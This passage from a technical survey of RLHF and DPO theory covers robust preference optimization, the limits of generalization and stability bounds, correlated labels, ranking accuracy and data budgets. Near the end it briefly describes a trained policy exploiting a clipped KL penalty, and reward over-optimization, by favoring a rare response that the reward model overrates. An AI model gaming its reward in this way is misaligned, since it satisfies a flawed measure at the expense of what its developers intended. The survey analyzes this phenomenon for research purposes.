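For log-linear policies whose comparisons vary in every direction under all the allowed changes, Jian and Yang prove that the parameter error falls as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group, so collecting more comparisons from the other groups doesn't improve this rate. The theorem assumes a fixed penalty on changes to the embeddings, so it does not cover the original problem with a fixed prompt radius.

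Their main experiment simulated the shifts by changing the mix of text clusters, replacing words with synonyms, and changing the reward. The table shows average accuracy for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| Group component only | 83.0% | 83.5% | 82.3% | 82.1% |
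| Prompt component only | 82.8% | 84.7% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| Preference component only | 82.8% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| Full TPO | 84.6% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.3% |

The full method did best. Its prompt component helped more against the preference shift than the preference component did, and about as much against the group shift as the group component did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general regularization.

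### Choosing the radius

Developers can't tell from the training data how large a future shift will be. In the total variation experiments, the best radius was 0.2 for reward models on RewardBench. On the two other unfamiliar datasets, it was 0.1 for PPO and 0.4 or 0.8 for DPO. Developers who have comparisons from a later period or a new group of users could use them to choose the radius, but the next shift may be different.

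If the radius is too large, the policy becomes overly conservative. The reference policy has a loss of $\log2\approx0.69$ on every comparison, whatever the label. In the example with four losses, the worst mean loss at a radius of 0.1 was 0.70, so the reference policy was slightly better by this standard.

With a KL set we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose that the policy class is unrestricted, data are unlimited, and a labeler prefers the better response with probability $p$. For a given temperature, the robust objective is smallest when $f$ minimizes

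$$p\,e^{\ell(f)/\tau}+(1-p)\,e^{\ell(-f)/\tau},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+1/\tau}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Every reward difference shrinks by the same factor. At $\tau=1$, the difference between the two presidential answers falls from 2 to 1. Plain DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $1+1/\tau$ would produce the same policy, so a fair test of KLDPO should include DPO with larger values of $\beta$. With a restricted policy class, reweighting can also change which comparisons the policy fits.

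High-loss comparisons may also be mistakes. At a fitted difference of 2, a label that favors the worse answer has a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.13 for the usual label. With $\tau=1$, each dissenting label gets 7.4 times as much weight as a usual one, so the 12% of labels that dissent receive half of the total weight. The extra weight helps if these labels come from a minority that will grow, but it is harmful if they are errors. Several methods in the previous section instead limit the influence of surprising labels.

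Researchers address these problems differently. Kim and colleagues shrink the set to the preference probabilities. Ramesh and colleagues offer a parameter that trades off the worst group's loss against the average loss, but leave open how to tune it. TPO limits how confident the policy can become. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips did best when Jian and Yang flipped training labels at random, while TPO did best when they flipped many labels among the pairs with the largest reward differences.

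Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimize the worst-case regret instead of maximizing the worst-case value. Regret is the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward. Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these by a total of 1.5. Maximizing the worst-case value gives each response half the time, as if the learned rewards contained no information. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives the response with the higher learned reward 83% of the time.

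In their experiment, the regret version reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the version that maximizes the worst-case value. This supports using regret to avoid excessive caution. The experiment does not test protection against new prompts, because the uncertainty set covers errors in the reward and keeps the prompts fixed.

### What the guarantees cover

The theorems of Mandal and colleagues and of Ramesh and colleagues are convergence guarantees for the optimizer, showing that training gets close to the minimum of the robust objective. The theorems for WDPO, KLDPO, Sahu and Wells's method and TPO concern estimation, showing that parameters learned from a finite dataset approach those that the same robust objective would give with unlimited data.

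Neither kind bounds the drop in true reward after a shift. If the new distribution lies within the uncertainty set, its expected loss can't exceed the worst-case loss, but that loss measures only how well the model predicts preferences between given pairs of responses. Bounding the drop in true reward still requires coverage, as in the earlier sections, and an uncertainty set whose radius is at least as large as the actual shift.

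The policy theorem of Mandal and colleagues comes closest, because it bounds the regularized reward under the worst allowed mix of prompts. However, the algorithm uses the learned reward, so if the reward model overrates invented biographies on every prompt, reweighting the prompts doesn't correct that error.

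## Where trained language models depart from the theorems' assumptions

Most of the theorems so far describe a simpler training procedure than the one developers run. The linear theorems, for example, assume that training changes only the $d$ weights of a last layer and keeps the features fixed. Developers usually train the whole network. Liu, Shi and Sun list 12,288 features for GPT-3's representation of a response, but the network has 175 billion weights.

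Training the whole network changes the features, which changes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and every coverage coefficient. Suppose a pretrained model gives almost the same features to an answer that names the right president and one that names the wrong president. Training only the last layer can barely separate the two answers, while training the whole network can move their features apart. But it also moves the features of responses that nobody compared, and a coverage coefficient computed before training doesn't bound the resulting errors.

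If training changes the weights only slightly, the score is approximately linear in those changes. The linear theorems then apply approximately, but with one feature for each weight in the network, so they help only if the comparisons vary mainly along a few directions. Frozen features can still work well, as they did in Pukdee and colleagues' experiment.

### Comparisons that are not independent

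The estimation lemma assumes that labels are independent once the pairs are fixed. The proof uses this assumption when it squares a sum of label errors, because the products of different errors average to zero only if the errors are uncorrelated.

Splitting a ranking into pairs breaks this assumption. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compared DPO on split pairs with a version that uses the whole ranking. With the same number of training steps, the whole-ranking version ordered responses slightly better at every model size.

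Labels from the same person are also correlated. Suppose 100 labelers each judge 100 pairs of a short and a long answer, and some consistently prefer long answers, so that any two errors by the same labeler have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the estimated preference for length is then $1+99\times0.05\approx6$ times as large as with independent labels, so the 10,000 labels are only as informative as about 1,700 independent ones. However many labels the same 100 people gave, they would be at most as informative as $100/0.05=2{,}000$ independent ones. A pessimistic algorithm that treated the labels as independent would use a confidence set about 2.4 times too narrow.

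The theorems for online training let earlier labels influence which pairs come next, but they still assume fresh noise in each label. Liu, Shi and Sun describe valid inference as largely an open problem when data are collected adaptively and labelers differ.

### Approximate model classes and inexact optimization

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a DPO-like loss with an added margin and assumes an approximate fit instead of an exact one. The best policy in the policy class may miss the target log-odds of each compared pair by up to a fixed amount.

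They also allow training to stop early. They prove that if the training loss is close to the lowest loss in the class, the policy's log-odds are close to the best policy's on average, with a constant that does not depend on the number of comparisons. They say the condition on the loss can be checked from training diagnostics.

However, the loss gap has to be very small. Near the minimum, a root-mean-square error of $\Delta$ in the log-odds raises the loss by about $\frac12\kappa\beta^2\Delta^2$, where $\kappa$ is the slope of the sigmoid. If every preference probability is 90% and $\beta=0.1$, then $\kappa=0.09$, and a gap of only 0.01 nats allows an error of about 4.7 nats, enough to multiply the odds between two responses by 110. Developers also don't know the lowest loss a large network could reach, so they can't measure the gap exactly.

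Two-stage RLHF has a similar problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer, since nobody can enumerate all responses to find the exact maximizer. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found that PPO and a different optimizer reached similar combinations of reward and KL divergence on two datasets. Either could still be far from the optimum. In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO fell well below the optimum.

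### How often trained models rank pairs correctly

Ranking accuracy is the share of labeled pairs for which a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. DPO does not target this directly. As Wills and colleagues point out, its loss compares the two responses' probability ratios to the reference policy, not their raw probabilities. If a share $p$ of labelers prefers $y_w$, exact optimization gives

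$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Even the exact optimum can therefore rank a pair wrongly. In the first section's example, the optimal policy at $\beta=4$ gives the better presidential answer only 29% of the time. Under the four premises listed earlier for DPO, DPO and RLHF both have the optimum above, so the wrong ranking comes from the KL penalty that both use. Yang and colleagues argue instead that the two methods have different objectives in such cases.

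*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used this formula to calculate how accurately four open models would rank pairs after perfect training. The median ideal accuracy over a range of $\beta$ was between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and on whether the calculation adjusted for length. The models' actual accuracy was 40% to 54%. The ideal figures may be too high, because the calculation treats a pair on which all raters agreed as an almost certain preference, and a few raters can agree by chance.

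They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. When its validation loss was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. To see why, let $c$ be the reference policy's log-odds in favor of the worse response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only once that pair's loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69 and, with $\beta=0.1$, must fall to 0.13 if $c=20$ and to 0.007 if $c=50$. Length alone can produce such gaps, since 50 extra tokens at one nat each lower a response's log-probability by 50 nats.

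Optimization failure does not fully explain the low accuracy, because developers also stop training when the validation loss is lowest. Fitting the training labels more closely would make predictions on new pairs worse. Higher ranking accuracy also doesn't always mean better answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that late in DPO training, the implicit reward of preferred responses stopped growing while that of rejected responses dropped sharply.

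*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) later measured DPO's ranking accuracy using versions of Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The UltraFeedback column gives accuracy on pairs similar to the training data. RM-Bench tests subtler differences, and in its hard cases the better response has the worse style.

| Model trained with DPO | UltraFeedback | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
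| Mistral-7B Base | 69.7% | 55.8% | 89.8% | 18.7% |
| Llama3-8B Base | 64.7% | 54.6% | 91.6% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 82.2% | 53.2% | 91.3% | 12.9% |
| Llama3-8B Instruct | 79.2% | 53.4% | 89.6% | 15.1% |

The UltraFeedback figures are much higher than those from 2024, but the test data and most of the models differ, so the difference doesn't measure progress. Accuracy on the hard cases is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so these models were systematically favoring the better style.

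*LLMAdBench* (September 2026) studies a different task, predicting whether people prefer one of two answers containing advertising or consider them tied. DPO on more than 21,000 examples raised the held-out accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 40% to 51% when the advertising was labeled, and from 37% to 56% when it was not. Most of the gain came in the first two passes over the data. All of these models are small, so the results don't show how large the gap is in the strongest current models.

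### Algorithmic stability

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyze policy training instead of reward estimation. (This is a different group from the one that studied people's actions at each step.) They call their framework end-to-end, but the policy trains on the true reward and $n$ counts prompts, not comparisons, so their bound doesn't cover label noise or reward-model error. The bound also assumes an exact KL term and a reward that is linear in fixed features.

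A training procedure is uniformly stable with constant $s$ if replacing any one training prompt changes the learned policy's regularized reward on any prompt by at most $s$. Memorizing the best response to each training prompt and otherwise copying the reference policy would be unstable, because removing a prompt would undo the whole improvement on it. A policy from a stable procedure does about as well on a training prompt as it would have done if the prompt had been new. Its average on the training prompts is then close to its average on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most of order

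$$s\,\log n\,\log\frac1\delta+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ limits the size of the regularized reward.

To bound $s$, they use the gradient of the training objective, which at $\beta=1$ is

$$\nabla J_n(\theta)=V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta).$$

$V(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. When the gradient is zero, any remaining error in the weights lies in directions along which the features of responses to the same training prompt never differ. The feature-coverage condition requires the features of every new response to lie almost entirely in the other directions, with a remainder that shrinks like $1/n$. The remaining error then has little effect on the policy's behavior on new prompts, so $s$ and the suboptimality are both of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

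The rate that Li and colleagues call dimension-free can still depend on the dimension through its constant, which grows as the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V$ shrinks. If features have length at most 1 and vary in 4,096 directions, that eigenvalue is at most 1/4,096. With 31,000 prompts, as in InstructGPT, and weights of length at most 1, their bound on $s$ is at least 3.1. The bound is then uninformative, because the regularized reward never exceeds 3 in absolute value.

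The result extends to policies trained by gradient ascent. After $T$ steps, the bound gains a term of order $T^{-1/4}$ if each step uses all $n$ prompts, or $T^{-1/8}$ if each step uses one. Matching the $1/\sqrt n$ rate then takes about $n^2$ steps in the first case and $n^4$ in the second. For 31,000 prompts, that is about a billion steps and $10^{18}$ steps, respectively. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, suboptimality fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

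In this theory, more training steps make the policy more stable. With a learned reward, more steps can also cause over-optimization, which the theorem doesn't capture because it assumes a reward without errors. The theory implies that practitioners should collect varied prompts. A prompt helps most if its possible responses differ in ways that responses to the existing prompts do not.

### A learned reward and a clipped KL penalty

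The KL divergence for a language model is a sum over all possible responses, which is too large to compute exactly. Training software instead samples responses from the policy and averages their log-ratios $\ell=\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Some implementations clip each log-ratio to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so that a few extreme values don't destabilize training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a separate clipping step in PPO, which limits how far each update can move token probabilities from those of the previous policy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) notes that theorists often avoid extreme log-ratios by assuming bounded densities.

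Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include both the clipping and the error of a learned reward. They measure a policy's objective on $n$ prompts with $K$ sampled responses each, using a reward model with scores between 0 and 1. Let $\hat J$ be this measurement and $J^*$ the objective with the true reward and the exact KL divergence. For a policy chosen before the prompts are drawn, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

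$$|\hat J-J^*|\ \le\ (1+2\beta\tau)\,a+C\sqrt{L}+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big],\qquad a=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

$L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution. $C$ is the square root of the density-ratio coverage coefficient when the prompt distribution stays the same, and can be larger if it changes.

The table shows an example with $n=10{,}000$, $K=4$, $\delta=0.05$, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and $C=5$. The reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, and 1% of log-ratios exceed the threshold by an average of 5.

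| Term | Cause | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Finitely many prompts and responses | 0.067 | More prompts, more responses or a lower $\tau$ |
| Reward shift | The policy's responses differ from those used to train the reward model | 0.5 | A more accurate reward model, or labels on responses closer to the policy's |
| Clipping | The clipped penalty differs from the exact one | 0.005 | A higher $\tau$ |

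More prompts would hardly help here, because the reward-shift term dominates. Developers can't calculate that term from preference labels, since comparisons don't determine absolute rewards. The theorem also bounds only the error in measuring a policy's value, not the policy's suboptimality, so the error can be small even when the policy is bad.

The sampling term grows if developers use the same prompts to choose the policy. Choosing among $M$ checkpoints adds only $\log M$ inside the square roots. Training the policy on those prompts instead adds the KL divergence between a distribution over trained weights and one fixed in advance. Even at 0.001 nats per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model would have a divergence of 7 million nats, and the sampling term in the example would exceed 80.

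The bound yields a rule for the clipping threshold. Raising $\tau$ slightly increases the sampling term at a rate of $2\beta a$ and reduces the clipping term at a rate of $\beta P(|\ell|>\tau)$. The two balance when

$$P(|\ell|>\tau)=2a.$$

In the example, this means clipping the most extreme 4.4% of log-ratios, or about 19% with 1,000 prompts and one response each. Tang and colleagues call the rule a heuristic if the same sample sets the threshold.

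The rule may be a poor guide for training, because the policy can exploit the clipped penalty. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=5$, the penalty on a response is at most 0.5. If the reward model scores a rare response at 1 and the reference policy's responses average 0.3, always giving the rare response improves the clipped objective, however rare it is. At a log-ratio of 30, the exact penalty would prevent this, because it would be 3 and the gain in reward is only 0.7.

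A second rule divides a computing budget between prompts and responses. If processing a new prompt costs $c_p$ and generating a response costs $c_r$, the sampling term is smallest at

$$K=\max\big\{1,\ (c_p/c_r)^{2/3}\big\}.$$

For measurement, one response per prompt is best when a prompt and a response cost the same, and four are best when a prompt costs eight times as much as a response. Some training methods need more responses per prompt. GRPO, for example, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The paper gives no rule for the number of preference labels.

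### Can worst-case bounds set a data budget?

Bounds with unknown constants are useful for comparing methods when they show what each method depends on. For example, the guarantee for a pessimistic method needs coverage of only one good policy, so a developer who can't collect broad data has a reason to prefer that method to a greedy one without knowing either constant. Comparing an upper bound for one method with a lower bound for another is stronger, as in the earlier discussion of χPO and DPO. Even then, the comparison applies to the hardest problems and may not describe a particular dataset.

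Constants can cancel when a bound is used to compare two ways of spending the same budget. In the rule for $K$, the factor $1+2\beta\tau$ multiplies both sampling terms and so has no effect. But the recommended $K$ still depends on whether the proof uses the ranges of the rewards or their variances, and Tang and colleagues derive a rule from each. If costs are equal and the variance of rewards between responses to one prompt is nine times the variance between the average rewards for different prompts, the variance rule recommends three responses per prompt instead of one.

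Predicting how many prompts training needs is much harder, even with known constants. Li and colleagues prove that if features vary in every direction, training recovers the exact true weights once the number of prompts passes an explicit threshold. With 4,096 features and the same limits on length as before, that threshold is at least 200 trillion prompts at $\delta=0.05$, whereas InstructGPT's developers used 31,000.

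A pilot study is a better basis for a budget. Developers can train on increasing amounts of data, measure the results on new labels and extrapolate. For example, if the trend in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* continued beyond 64,000 comparisons, raising reward-model accuracy by another 3.3 percentage points would take about 512,000 comparisons in total.

Developers should estimate the slope of that curve as well as its height, because the error can fall much more slowly than a theorem's $1/\sqrt n$ rate, as it did in Pukdee and colleagues' simulation with a neural network. The pilot should also include fresh human judgments of the optimized policy's responses, because a reward model can become more accurate on held-out pairs while still giving too high a score to the responses that training makes more likely.
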